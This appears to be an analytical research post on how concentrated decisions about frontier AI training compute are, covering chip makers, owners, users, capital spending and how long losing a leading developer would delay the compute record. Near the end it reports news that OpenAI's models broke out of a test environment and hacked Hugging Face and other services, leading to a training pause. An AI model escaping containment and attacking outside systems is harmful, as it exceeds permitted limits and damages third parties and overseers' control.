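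Factories also became so expensive that most manufacturers dropped out. After GlobalFoundries abandoned its 7-nanometre process in 2018, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were still competing at the leading edge. Progress still continued, and when Intel's 10-nanometre process ran years late, TSMC and Samsung moved ahead. So a trend with about three decision-makers can continue despite problems at one of them, as long as the others can and will take its customers.

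Many people therefore contributed ideas to Moore's law, but eventually very few decided on the largest investments. An engineer who invents a better etching method adds nothing to the trend until a manufacturer pays for a factory that uses it.

The same distinction applies to the quarter of compute growth that comes from chips, although sources disagree about whose ideas matter most. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, credits his company's designers with most of a 1,000-fold gain in how fast a single chip runs AI models over a decade. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post on Nvidia's blog, Merritt reports that Dally attributes 16x to simpler number formats, 12.5x to more complex instructions, 2x to a technique for simplifying models, and only 2.5x, or 13% of the gain on a log scale, to better manufacturing.

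That is a poor guide to price-performance, because Epoch's measure adjusts for number formats and so excludes the largest item on Dally's list. A commenter on Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* held number formats constant and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, attributing a 1.35x yearly gain in speed per unit of chip area to denser transistors (1.25x) and Nvidia's designs (1.1x). The disagreement hardly affects a count of decision-makers, because Nvidia decides what to design and TSMC decides which factories to build.

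Funding for chip progress comes from a somewhat broader group than the one making decisions about it, because people who buy phones and ordinary computers also help pay for better manufacturing. Fewer actors control prices. Epoch AI's figures include Nvidia's profit margin, so Nvidia could immediately change measured price-performance by changing its prices. The average dollar spent on AI chips in late 2025 bought less than half the performance of a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e, partly because Google pays little more than production cost for its own chips. The chip-driven quarter of the growth therefore depends on many actors for its ideas and partly for its funding, but a few firms make nearly all the investment and pricing decisions.

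### If frontier budgets froze

If every developer held the cost of its largest training run at today's level, frontier training compute would grow only as fast as chip price-performance, at 1.49x a year. It would double every 1.7 years instead of every 5.2 months. Repeating the 10,000-fold growth since 2020 would take about 23 years, or between 18 and 30 years across Epoch's interval for chip improvement.

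If nobody had spent more on a training run than OpenAI spent on GPT-3, and chips had improved 1.49x a year from 2020, the largest run in mid-2026 would have used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Google came close to that in April 2022 with PaLM, which used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate.

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov argues that funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Without that success, growth in the compute of the largest runs would fall from 3.55x a year to 1.4x, and repeating this decade's scaling would take until about 2050. In the discussion of the post, Nesov moved the date to 2045 after allowing for spending to grow 1.1x a year after the slowdown.

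Holding annual spending on chips constant would take longer to have its full effect than holding the cost of training runs constant, because each year's chips would add to those already installed. For example, a company's chip spending might grow 3.5x a year and then level off. If computing power per dollar kept improving 1.49x a year and the company retired no chips, its total capacity would still grow 2.2x in the first year, 1.8x in the second and 1.7x in the third.

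The weakest assumption in the counterfactual is that chips would keep improving at the same rate. One commenter on Nesov's post objected that if spending on AI chips stopped growing, research spending at Nvidia and its suppliers would stop growing too. The findings of Bloom and colleagues support the objection. If research effort stayed constant while its productivity fell 6.8% a year, the rate of progress would halve in about ten years. Nesov replied that the trend has outlasted many of its earlier causes, and that the research benefits of the current boom have yet to arrive because chips take years to develop.

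If demand stopped growing, chip sellers might have to accept lower margins, and the same budget would then buy more compute. Nesov estimates that avoidable margins make up at most 60% of the cost of a training system. Removing them all would be a one-time gain worth about 2.8 years of progress at 1.4x a year.

If budgets were frozen, AI capabilities would slow less than training compute, because better algorithms let developers achieve the same performance with fewer operations. Gundlach and colleagues estimate this effect at 2.8x a year. Combined with chip improvement of 1.49x a year, it would give the equivalent of 4.2x annual growth in compute, compared with 14x when compute itself grows fivefold. On a log scale, 4.2x is a little over half the current pace. The 4.2x figure may be optimistic, since researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

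A slowdown in budget growth well short of a freeze would push the trend below Epoch's interval of 4x to 6x a year. If chips improve 1.49x a year, compute growth drops below 4x once budgets grow by less than 2.7x a year instead of 3.5x, a slowdown of about a fifth on a log scale. If budgets keep growing 3.5x a year, chip improvement would have to fall from 49% a year to 14% to have the same effect, a slowdown of about two-thirds on the same scale.

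## How many organisations decide on frontier compute

Larger budgets supplied about three-quarters of the growth in training compute, but it isn't always obvious whose budgets they were. OpenAI, for example, rents a large data centre in Abilene, Texas. According to Epoch AI, as of April 2026 Crusoe and Blue Owl owned some or all of the site, and Oracle was reportedly buying all of its chips. Abilene would count as Oracle's by chip ownership but as OpenAI's by use. The decision to build it depended on both companies, because Oracle would have had little reason to order so many chips without OpenAI, its largest cloud customer, and OpenAI could not have rented them if Oracle had declined. Owners, users and decision-makers therefore need to be counted separately.

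### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip in 8-bit arithmetic. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the hyperscalers' share of the total rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, so ownership became more concentrated.

Older articles give lower figures for the five companies' share. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) has "more than 60%", and Epoch AI at first announced about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The main reason seems to be that Epoch AI had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under unlisted owners, which added about a million H100-equivalents to the world total. The five companies' 14.3 million H100-equivalents were 68% of that total before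 Epoch AI corrected the mistake on April 15, 2026, and about 71% afterward.

These data are detailed enough to compute the Herfindahl index, H, and the effective number of owners, 1/H. The table covers the seven companies whose holdings Epoch estimates individually. It uses Network World's rounded figures for Microsoft ("just under 3.5 million"), Amazon and Oracle ("just over 1 million").

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of 20 million | Share squared |
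|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25.0% | 0.0625 |
| Microsoft | 3.45 | 17.3% | 0.0298 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 0.0156 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5% | 0.0132 |
| Oracle | 1.05 | 5.3% | 0.0028 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3% | 0.0018 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.55 | 2.8% | 0.0008 |
| Everyone else | 4.3 | 21.5% | 0 to 0.009 |

The first seven squares add up to 0.126. Epoch thinks CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner, so no company in the last row should hold more than about 4.3%. Even if five companies of CoreWeave's size owned everything in that row, they would add only 0.009. H is therefore between 0.126 and 0.136, and the effective number of owners is between 7.4 and 7.9.

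An error in the estimate for one company has little effect on the result. Epoch's 90% interval for Google's fleet runs from 4.25 to 5.85 million, and using the ends of that interval would change the upper figure from 7.9 to 8.5 or 7.3 respectively. The division between companies is less certain than their combined share. Nvidia has said that its five largest cloud and hyperscale customers account for a little over half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each one buys. Epoch divides the total using analysts' estimates, such as 21% for Microsoft and about 13% for Meta in 2025, and checks the results against the companies' capital spending.

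If about eight owners held equal shares of the world's chips and made independent choices, growth in the total stock would be 36% as volatile as a single owner's. With a thousand such owners, it would be 3% as volatile. Google's squared share makes up half of H, the sum of all owners' squared shares, so Google alone would cause about half of the variance in total growth if all the owners were equally volatile.

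### Who uses them

Owners rent out many of their chips, sometimes to competitors. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported that AI revenue at SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, partly because of computing leases.

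In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much computing power five developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (millions) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | OpenAI's disclosure of its power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's fleet, and a guess at DeepMind's share |
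| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's fleet, and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | the size of its data centres |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch estimates OpenAI's chip count from the 1.9 gigawatts of capacity that OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025. Epoch assumes that OpenAI's new chips matched the mix Nvidia had been selling, after a delay for installation, and converts watts into chips using each type's power draw. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the power-based estimate.

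The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in a memo to investors, and may have had an incentive to understate a competitor's capacity. That figure is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by using Google's and Amazon's chips.

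To estimate Google DeepMind's compute, Epoch starts with Google's 4.98 million H100-equivalents, assumes that 69% were running, and assigns 46% of those to DeepMind. Epoch derives the 46% from a statement by Google's finance chief that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business, and from guesses about DeepMind's share of each half. Epoch calls its corresponding range for Meta "vibe-sy".

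Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) compares these amounts with the world total. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if companies take three months to install the chips they buy, or about 12 million if they take six. OpenAI's share was therefore between 11% and 15%. The article concludes that the five developers together probably used less than half. The later estimates in the table add up to 6.1 million for the five, which is 38% of the larger total but 51% of the smaller one, so "less than half" is likely but not certain.

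The effective number of users depends on which group is counted. Among the five developers, it is 4.5. Across all AI computing in the world, it would be 17 to 31 if every other user were tiny. That range is an upper limit, because the systems that choose advertisements and posts at Google and Meta are also large users.

### Who pays, and whom they pay

Capital expenditure (capex) is a better guide to current decisions than the stock of chips, which reflects several years of purchases. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) found that six listed companies, the five hyperscalers and SpaceX, were investing at an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter of 2026. Their quarterly capex had risen sevenfold since the end of 2022.

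*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives figures for the four largest spenders. Microsoft's quarterly figure below is its total of just over $210 billion for all four, minus the figures for the other three.

| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
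| Microsoft | about $45 billion | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Klein's annual rate implies about $250 billion a quarter, which leaves roughly $40 billion for Oracle and SpaceX. The effective number of spenders among the six is then between 4.6 and 4.9, depending on how those two split the $40 billion. Including smaller companies would raise it only slightly. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, planned to spend $30–35 billion in all of 2026, less than Amazon spent every six weeks in the third quarter. Not all of this money goes to AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of its capex, and much of the rest went to things like warehouses. Counting only Amazon's cloud capex would bring the effective number to around five.

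Amazon's and Google's spending more than doubled in a year, while Meta's rose 80% and Microsoft's rose only about 30%, judging by the same subtraction. But in October all four planned to spend more than they had planned in January, so their decisions may be less independent than they appear from the quarterly growth rates.

Most of the money then goes to an even smaller group of suppliers. Klein names six: Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom (which helps Google design its TPUs and supplies them), and the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix. Nvidia had sold over 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Google's TPUs made up another 3.7 million. With those shares, the effective number of chip designers is about two. The effective number of manufacturers of leading AI chips is close to one, since TSMC makes nearly all of them.

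A single supplier's decision about capacity can limit every buyer because an AI server needs processors, memory and networking in roughly fixed proportions. Suppose TSMC can make enough processors in a year for 12 million H100-equivalents, but the memory makers can supply only enough for 10 million. Buyers then get 10 million in total, however much they are willing to spend. Amazon could get a million more only by outbidding other buyers, which would raise prices. Building more memory factories takes years, so this year's limit depends on what a few boards approved some time ago.

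The limit constrains buyers less if another supplier can step in. If one memory maker expands too slowly, the other two can make up part of the shortfall. A customer of TSMC has fewer options, because moving a design to another manufacturer takes a lot of time and engineering. Switching chip designers may not help either, because TSMC makes both Nvidia's chips and Google's TPUs. One industry analyst, cited by Epoch AI, says that Google has had to install large numbers of Nvidia chips because it can't get enough TPUs.

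Signs of such limits appeared in 2026. Hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of the year, and Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity. But Klein reports that the tight supply of processors and memory has led to more investment further up the supply chain.

Nvidia also influences who the owners are. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia supports neoclouds, sometimes by investing in them, to stop a few powerful buyers from dominating the market. The modest spread of ownership beyond the hyperscalers therefore results partly from Nvidia's strategy.

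### Whose agreement a large run needs

A developer needs the cooperation of at least one chip owner and several suppliers. Google comes closest to deciding alone, because it owns its chips, designs many of them and runs its own laboratory, though it still depends on Broadcom, TSMC and the memory makers. OpenAI and Anthropic have to rent chips, but they can choose among several companies. OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave and has since added Google and Amazon. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google and has since added CoreWeave and SpaceX.

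Renting compute from several companies protects a developer if one of them refuses to supply it, but replacing the lost capacity takes time. At the end of 2025, a single Amazon campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic, around 40% of all the compute Anthropic used. Replacing that much would have been hard because few spare chips were available.

Anthropic says in its filing to go public, quoted by Klein, that it is developing its own data-centre infrastructure, partly to rely less on cloud companies. It plans to lease the buildings and buy some of the equipment. Broadcom has reported $21 billion in TPU orders from Anthropic.

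Purchases like these would make ownership look more dispersed without adding a decision-maker at the frontier. If Anthropic had owned a million of Google's H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the effective number of owners would have been 9.4 instead of 7.9. The same five developers would still have decided the size of their training runs, though Anthropic would have needed less cooperation from the others.

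Fourteen companies belong to at least one of these groups: the five developers (counting Google and Meta once each), Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, and the six suppliers. Any of them could probably change how much compute is available for frontier training by changing its own plans. But the nine that aren't developers can only make a large training run easier or harder, unless they start training frontier models themselves.

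### More than thirty large models

The best evidence for a broader group of decision-makers is the number of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold that the European Union's AI Act uses to identify the most powerful general-purpose models. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 such models. It thought another 22 were below the threshold but couldn't rule them out. The 33 came from twelve developers: the five with the most compute, plus ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu in China, Mistral in France, the Saudi oil company Aramco, and Inflection and Nvidia in the United States.

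Many organisations have trained models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which shows that training a model on the scale of GPT-4 doesn't require a hyperscaler's budget. But their number is weak evidence of how many compete at the frontier, because the threshold stays fixed while the frontier moves. A 10²⁵ FLOP model used about half as much compute as the largest known model when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and about a forty-sixth as much when xAI released Grok 3 in early 2025. The number of developers above the threshold therefore grows every year, even if the number competing to train the largest model stays the same.

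Raising the cut-off to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP reduces the count to five developers. Only six models on the list have estimates that high, and they come from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, the same five developers whose compute Epoch later estimated. Eight models have no numerical estimate, but all eight are from OpenAI or Google, so they couldn't add a sixth developer. The other seven developers made ten of the 33 models, and those ten account for about 13% of the training compute on the list. The largest of them, Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, used about a thirteenth of Grok 3's compute. Many of these estimates are rough, but an error would have to be very large to put one of the seven near the record.

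The list is more than a year old, and Chinese developers are the most likely to have closed the gap since then. Poleg found in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models. Epoch AI's (2026) figures on compute use don't show how much of it any Chinese developer controls, because they so far cover only American companies.

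Ownership data instead give a rough limit on the compute available to Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' combined share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents. Chips smuggled past American export controls could add between 300,000 and 1.6 million. Even the highest total, about 2.7 million, is about one and a half times what OpenAI used, and many companies share it. The limit isn't strict, because Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, as ByteDance does from Oracle. But to match OpenAI, a Chinese developer would have needed an unusually large part of the country's chips or a very large foreign provider to rent from.

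Developers of open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are much closer to the frontier in performance than in compute. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. If performance depended only on training compute, which grows fivefold a year at the frontier, a four-month lag would correspond to a 1.7-fold gap in compute. The known gaps have often been much larger, so better methods or learning from other developers' models must make up the difference. Open-weight developers may push the leaders to spend more by competing for customers, but they don't set the compute record.

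### The compute outside the frontier laboratories

At least half of the world's AI computing power was probably used for something other than frontier AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI suggests that the other users include smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models, and researchers in fields such as biology and robotics. Recommendation systems for advertisements and posts also use a lot, and governments outside the United States are promoting their own data centres. A measure of the world's total computing power would include all of these, and would look much more like a many-actor trend than the frontier does.

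These users have little direct influence on the frontier. If each of them bought 20% fewer chips next year, total purchases would fall, but OpenAI or Google could still train a model as large as planned, or perhaps a larger one, since chips would be cheaper and easier to get. If the five developers instead cut their largest runs by 20%, the frontier would fall by 20%, even if other users bought the spare chips and total purchases stayed the same.

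Other users have a larger indirect effect. Their purchases help pay for Nvidia's next designs and TSMC's next factories, and give the hyperscalers a reason to build data centres that a frontier developer might later want. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to increase their compute faster than the world total only because so many chips were going elsewhere.

Some companies outside the group of five could also attempt a record training run. A run as large as Grok 4's, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, needs around 160,000 H100s for three months at 40% utilisation. Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave each owned several times that many H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, although they had rented much of this capacity to others. Microsoft and Amazon also have their own AI laboratories, but Epoch doesn't know how much compute these use. The number of companies that could attempt a record run is therefore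 closer to ten than five, but most of the additional companies would have to turn away paying customers to do it.

Companies that have both a frontier laboratory and other large uses for chips can shift compute more easily. Meta had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. Epoch guesses that Meta's frontier laboratory used half of them and that most of the rest were used to choose which advertisements and posts to show people. In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute". Moving another tenth of Meta's chips to the laboratory would give it about 170,000 more H100-equivalents, over ten times the number of chips that trained Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, without changing the world's total compute.

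## Why the frontier is a record and not a sum

The world's total computing power is the sum of everyone's chips, but the frontier consists of the largest training runs, so it behaves like a maximum, as a sporting record does. Suppose five developers train models with 10, 5, 4, 2 and 1 units of compute. If the third developer drops out, the total falls by 18% but the maximum stays at 10, as it would if everyone except the first developer dropped out. If the first drops out, the total falls by 45% and the maximum by half.

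A sum is steadier when it has many contributors, because one's good year can offset another's bad one. The frontier is a maximum, so a small developer's good year doesn't raise it unless that developer beats the leader. Suppose the sizes of developers' runs, on a log scale, are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. Going from five developers to a thousand cuts the standard deviation of the average by a factor of about 14, but that of the largest draw only falls from 0.67*s* to 0.35*s*.

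Poleg's *Frontier training compute* plots the record as the running maximum of Epoch AI's estimates, so the line can never fall. If the leader gave up, the line would stay flat until someone else passed the old record.

Epoch's trend follows the top five or ten models, but that doesn't change the argument much. Removing the largest run moves every other run up one place. If each run is half the size of the next larger one, the typical size of the top five then halves, just as the record does. The drop is larger if the removed developer had several models in the group.

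### The cost of losing the leader

A maximum depends on how close the runner-up is. Say the leader's largest run uses C₁ FLOP, the runner-up's uses C₂, and the leader disappears. If the runner-up's compute grows by a factor *g* every year, its largest run after *t* years uses C₂ × *g*ᵗ. It matches the lost run when C₂ × *g*ᵗ = C₁, and solving for *t* gives

delay in years = ln(C₁/C₂) / ln *g*

With a twofold gap and *g* = 5, the delay is 0.693 / 1.609 ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months. This is the doubling time, because the runner-up has to double its compute once. The last column of the table uses 1.49x, the growth rate if budgets stayed fixed and only chips improved.

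| Leader's run compared with runner-up's | Runner-up grows 5x a year | 3x a year | 1.49x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as large | 3 weeks | 1 month | 3 months |
| 2 times | 5 months | 8 months | 21 months |
| 5 times | 12 months | 18 months | 4 years |
| 10 times | 17 months | 25 months | 5.8 years |

If the runner-up keeps growing at the old rate, the curve moves to the right by the length of the delay and then continues at the same slope. Whether growth stays within Epoch's interval of 4x to 6x a year then depends on the period over which it is measured. Losing a leader with a twofold lead would cut fivefold growth to 2.5x if measured over one year, but only to about 4.5x a year over six years. Growth measured over one year stays above 4x if the lead is smaller than 1.25x. That limit rises to about 2x over three years and 3.8x over six.

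Adding more developers doesn't necessarily shorten the delay. If the sizes of training runs followed Zipf's law, the largest run would have a 50% chance of being more than twice the size of the second-largest, whether there were ten developers or ten thousand. Most of the added runs would be small, and the occasional very large one would be as likely to open a new gap as to close an existing one.

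The sizes of actual training runs are also very uneven. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports a historical median of three notable models a year with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. If at least one of them belongs to a different developer from the leader, losing the leader would delay the frontier by at most 17 months at fivefold annual growth. Epoch's projection for 2030 ranges from three such models to 56. In the scenario with three, only one or two developers keep investing at the highest level, so losing the leader could leave nobody close behind.

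### When the runner-up can't simply take over

The formula gives too short a delay if the runner-up was spending mainly to keep up with the leader. With the leader gone, the runner-up's training compute might grow 3x a year instead of 5x. A twofold gap would then take eight months to close instead of five, and the frontier would keep falling further behind its old path afterwards.

A close runner-up protects the frontier only against events that affect one of the two developers, not against the loss of a supplier they share. If TSMC stopped delivering chips for six months, the leader and the runner-up would both stop adding hardware, and the frontier would lose roughly six months however close together they were.

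Developers increasingly share suppliers. OpenAI has added Anthropic's main providers, Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists a partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia that includes $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's cloud. Each developer now depends less on any one supplier, but a serious problem at Amazon, Google or Microsoft is more likely to affect both.

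The delay can also be shorter than the formula implies. A developer that trained a smaller model because it wanted its chips for something else could catch up by reassigning them. It might also take over the chips the leader had been using.

### The record holders since GPT-3

The table lists the main holders of the compute record, according to Epoch's estimates. It leaves out some smaller increases in the record between GPT-3 and PaLM, such as the one from Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model from Microsoft and Nvidia.

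| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8.3x |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 8.4x |
| Gemini Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.4x |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 9.2x |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.1x |

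The record rose in irregular jumps, but from GPT-3 to Grok 4 it grew by an average of 4.3x a year. No later run has a credible public estimate above Grok 4's.

One way to test how much a single developer mattered is to remove its models from the list and leave the rest unchanged. Without GPT-4, the record would have been lower for at most nine months, until Gemini Ultra appeared. This assumes Google would have trained Gemini Ultra anyway, which is uncertain because Google and OpenAI were rivals.

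Removing xAI makes more difference. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, used about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If that had been the largest run in July 2025, the record would have grown only 3.4x a year since GPT-3, below the interval of 4x to 6x. To keep growth above 4x, another developer would have had to train a model with about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI may have done so with GPT-4.5, which Epoch places in the same generation as Grok 3.

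The delay formula puts Grok 4's lead over Claude Opus 4 at about nine months of growth. But Epoch calls its figure for Opus 4 speculative and thinks the true figure was probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. Across that range, the lead was between seven and 17 months.

The estimate for Grok 4 is also rough. Epoch AI puts the run at 246 million H100-hours, or a little over 100 days on 100,000 chips, and its cost at $490 million. It scaled these figures up from what was known about Grok 3, using statements from xAI that were often vague. At 30–50% of an H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 246 million hours would give between 2.6 and 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The published estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ may therefore be somewhat high, unless xAI used a faster number format for part of the run. If the true figure was 3 × 10²⁶, Grok 4 used twice as much compute as Opus 4, a lead equal to five months of trend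 growth.

Records are especially vulnerable to errors in outside estimates of training compute. When several runs are about the same size and outsiders misjudge each of them at random, the most overestimated run gets the record. Averaging over many models would cancel some of these errors.

The developer with the most chips doesn't always hold the record. At the end of 2025, five months after Grok 4's release, SpaceXAI had just over a third of OpenAI's compute, by Epoch AI's central estimates. OpenAI could have trained a model as large as Grok 4 in three months with less than a tenth of its chips.

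OpenAI had good reasons not to attempt a much larger run earlier. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer in 2025 that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would probably have used about half of the company's GPUs for three months, which "would be pretty irresponsible". OpenAI needed those chips for experiments and customers. The record therefore depends on how much computing power a developer has and how much of it the developer is willing to put into one model.

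If total compute determines how soon a rival could replace the leader, the gaps are fairly small. OpenAI's compute grew about 4x a year. At that rate, Google DeepMind was less than a month behind OpenAI at the end of 2025, Anthropic was about three months behind and SpaceXAI about nine. These are central estimates, and Epoch's interval for Google DeepMind is wide enough that Google DeepMind may have been ahead of OpenAI.

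### Growth within single companies

The delay formula uses the runner-up's growth rate, so it matters whether individual companies' training compute has grown as fast as the frontier. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI measured this for three companies, using models that ranked in the top ten of each company's own releases.

| Company | Period | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 2.5x–10.2x |
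| Google DeepMind | July 2012 to May 2024 | 4.9x | 3.8x–6.1x |
| Meta | July 2015 to May 2024 | 7.1x | 4.8x–10.1x |

The first two are 90% intervals. Epoch describes Meta's as 90% in one place and 80% in another. Epoch left out Anthropic, which had released too few models to show a trend.

All three central estimates are near or above fivefold growth a year, so any of these companies might have continued the trend from a somewhat lower level if the others had left. The evidence for OpenAI is weak, though, because the range of its estimate is wide. Over three years, growth of 2.5x a year multiplies compute by 16, while growth of 10.2x a year multiplies it by more than a thousand. Using only OpenAI's main GPT models gives 10.9x a year, but that rate comes from five models and has an interval of 4x to 63x.

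The figure for Google DeepMind is more precise, partly because it covers more years and several research groups. Epoch counts models from both Google Brain and DeepMind throughout, although they were separate laboratories until Google merged them in April 2023. For most of the period, the growth attributed to Google DeepMind therefore reflects the choices of at least two laboratories with the same parent.

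From 2010 to May 2024, training compute in Epoch's data grew 5.3x a year for the top five models and 5.4x for the top twenty, and every cut-off in between gave a rate from 5.15x to 5.44x. So the models just below the top kept pace with the largest ones, as the delay formula requires of a runner-up. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the groups overlap heavily. The published results start at five models, so they don't measure the growth of the record alone.

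Two systems from a single laboratory affected the trend much more than the choice of cut-off did. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were DeepMind programs that played the board game Go, and most of their training compute went into simulating games to produce data to learn from. Including them lowers Epoch's growth rate for the frontier since 2018 from 4.2x a year to 3.3x, with an interval of 2.8x to 4.1x.

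Over six years, growth of 4.2x a year multiplies compute about 5,500-fold, and growth of 3.3x a year multiplies it about 1,300-fold. The two systems lower the later growth rate because they raise the starting point of the later trend. They hardly affect the rate since 2010, which is 5.3x a year with or without them. If the fitted curve can include a sudden jump, the two systems lower the later rate only from 4.8x to 4.4x a year.

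Epoch excludes the AlphaGo systems because they are unlike most modern AI models. That makes sense for forecasting the compute of language models, but it also removes some of the best evidence of how far one laboratory can move the frontier, since DeepMind could decide on its own to use that much compute on Go.

### Colossus 1 gets a new user

Anthropic rents Colossus 1, xAI's first large data centre, from SpaceX. Epoch AI believes xAI trained Grok 4 at its Colossus complex in Memphis. Anthropic announced the rental on May 6, 2026, less than a year after Grok 4's release, and expected access to more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 GPUs within the month.

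SpaceX had planned to use Colossus 1 itself. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company had delays passing data between Colossus 1 and two other campuses more than ten miles away. Ageing network equipment and mixed generations of Nvidia chips added to the problem. The newer sites have uniform Blackwell chips, so Colossus 1 was worth more as a rental.

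The hardware therefore outlasted its owner's plan for it, and changed users much faster than anyone could have built a replacement. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Its record of the site puts Colossus 1 at 276,000 H100-equivalents, almost a quarter of all the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025. If a leading developer failed, its competitors might be able to take over its chips within weeks, so the delay to the frontier could be much shorter than the formula implies.

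Anthropic rented Colossus 1 to serve customers, not to set a compute record. It said the site would directly increase capacity for Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic was using it to run models and that SpaceX was preparing Colossus 2 for frontier training. On paper, 276,000 H100-equivalents could train a model with about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months at 40% utilisation, which is more than Grok 4 used. It is less clear whether such a mix of chips could do so in practice. Anthropic may still have gained some training capacity indirectly, by moving customers to Colossus 1 and freeing chips elsewhere.

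The rental is also a mild test, because SpaceX, which owns the chips, was solvent and stayed in the business. It kept Colossus 2, which had 1.5 million H100-equivalents by November 2026 and was the largest known AI data centre. Asianet Newsable reported that the agreement with Anthropic runs until May 2029, but that SpaceX can take capacity back if it needs more. Transferring chips after a bankruptcy could take longer, since lenders and landlords might first have to settle who controls them.

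Demand for GPUs was high. A few weeks after Anthropic's deal, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, according to Fortune (2026). If demand were lower, chips that a developer no longer wanted could sit idle.

### A pause in training and a cancelled release

OpenAI interrupted its own training in the summer of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on August 28.

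At fivefold annual growth, frontier compute rises about 6% in two weeks and 14% in a month, so a pause of that length is far too small to detect in public estimates. New chips probably kept arriving during the pause, in which case OpenAI could make up some of the lost time with a larger run later. Its main competitor, Anthropic, did not join the pause. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were good enough to continue without slowing down.

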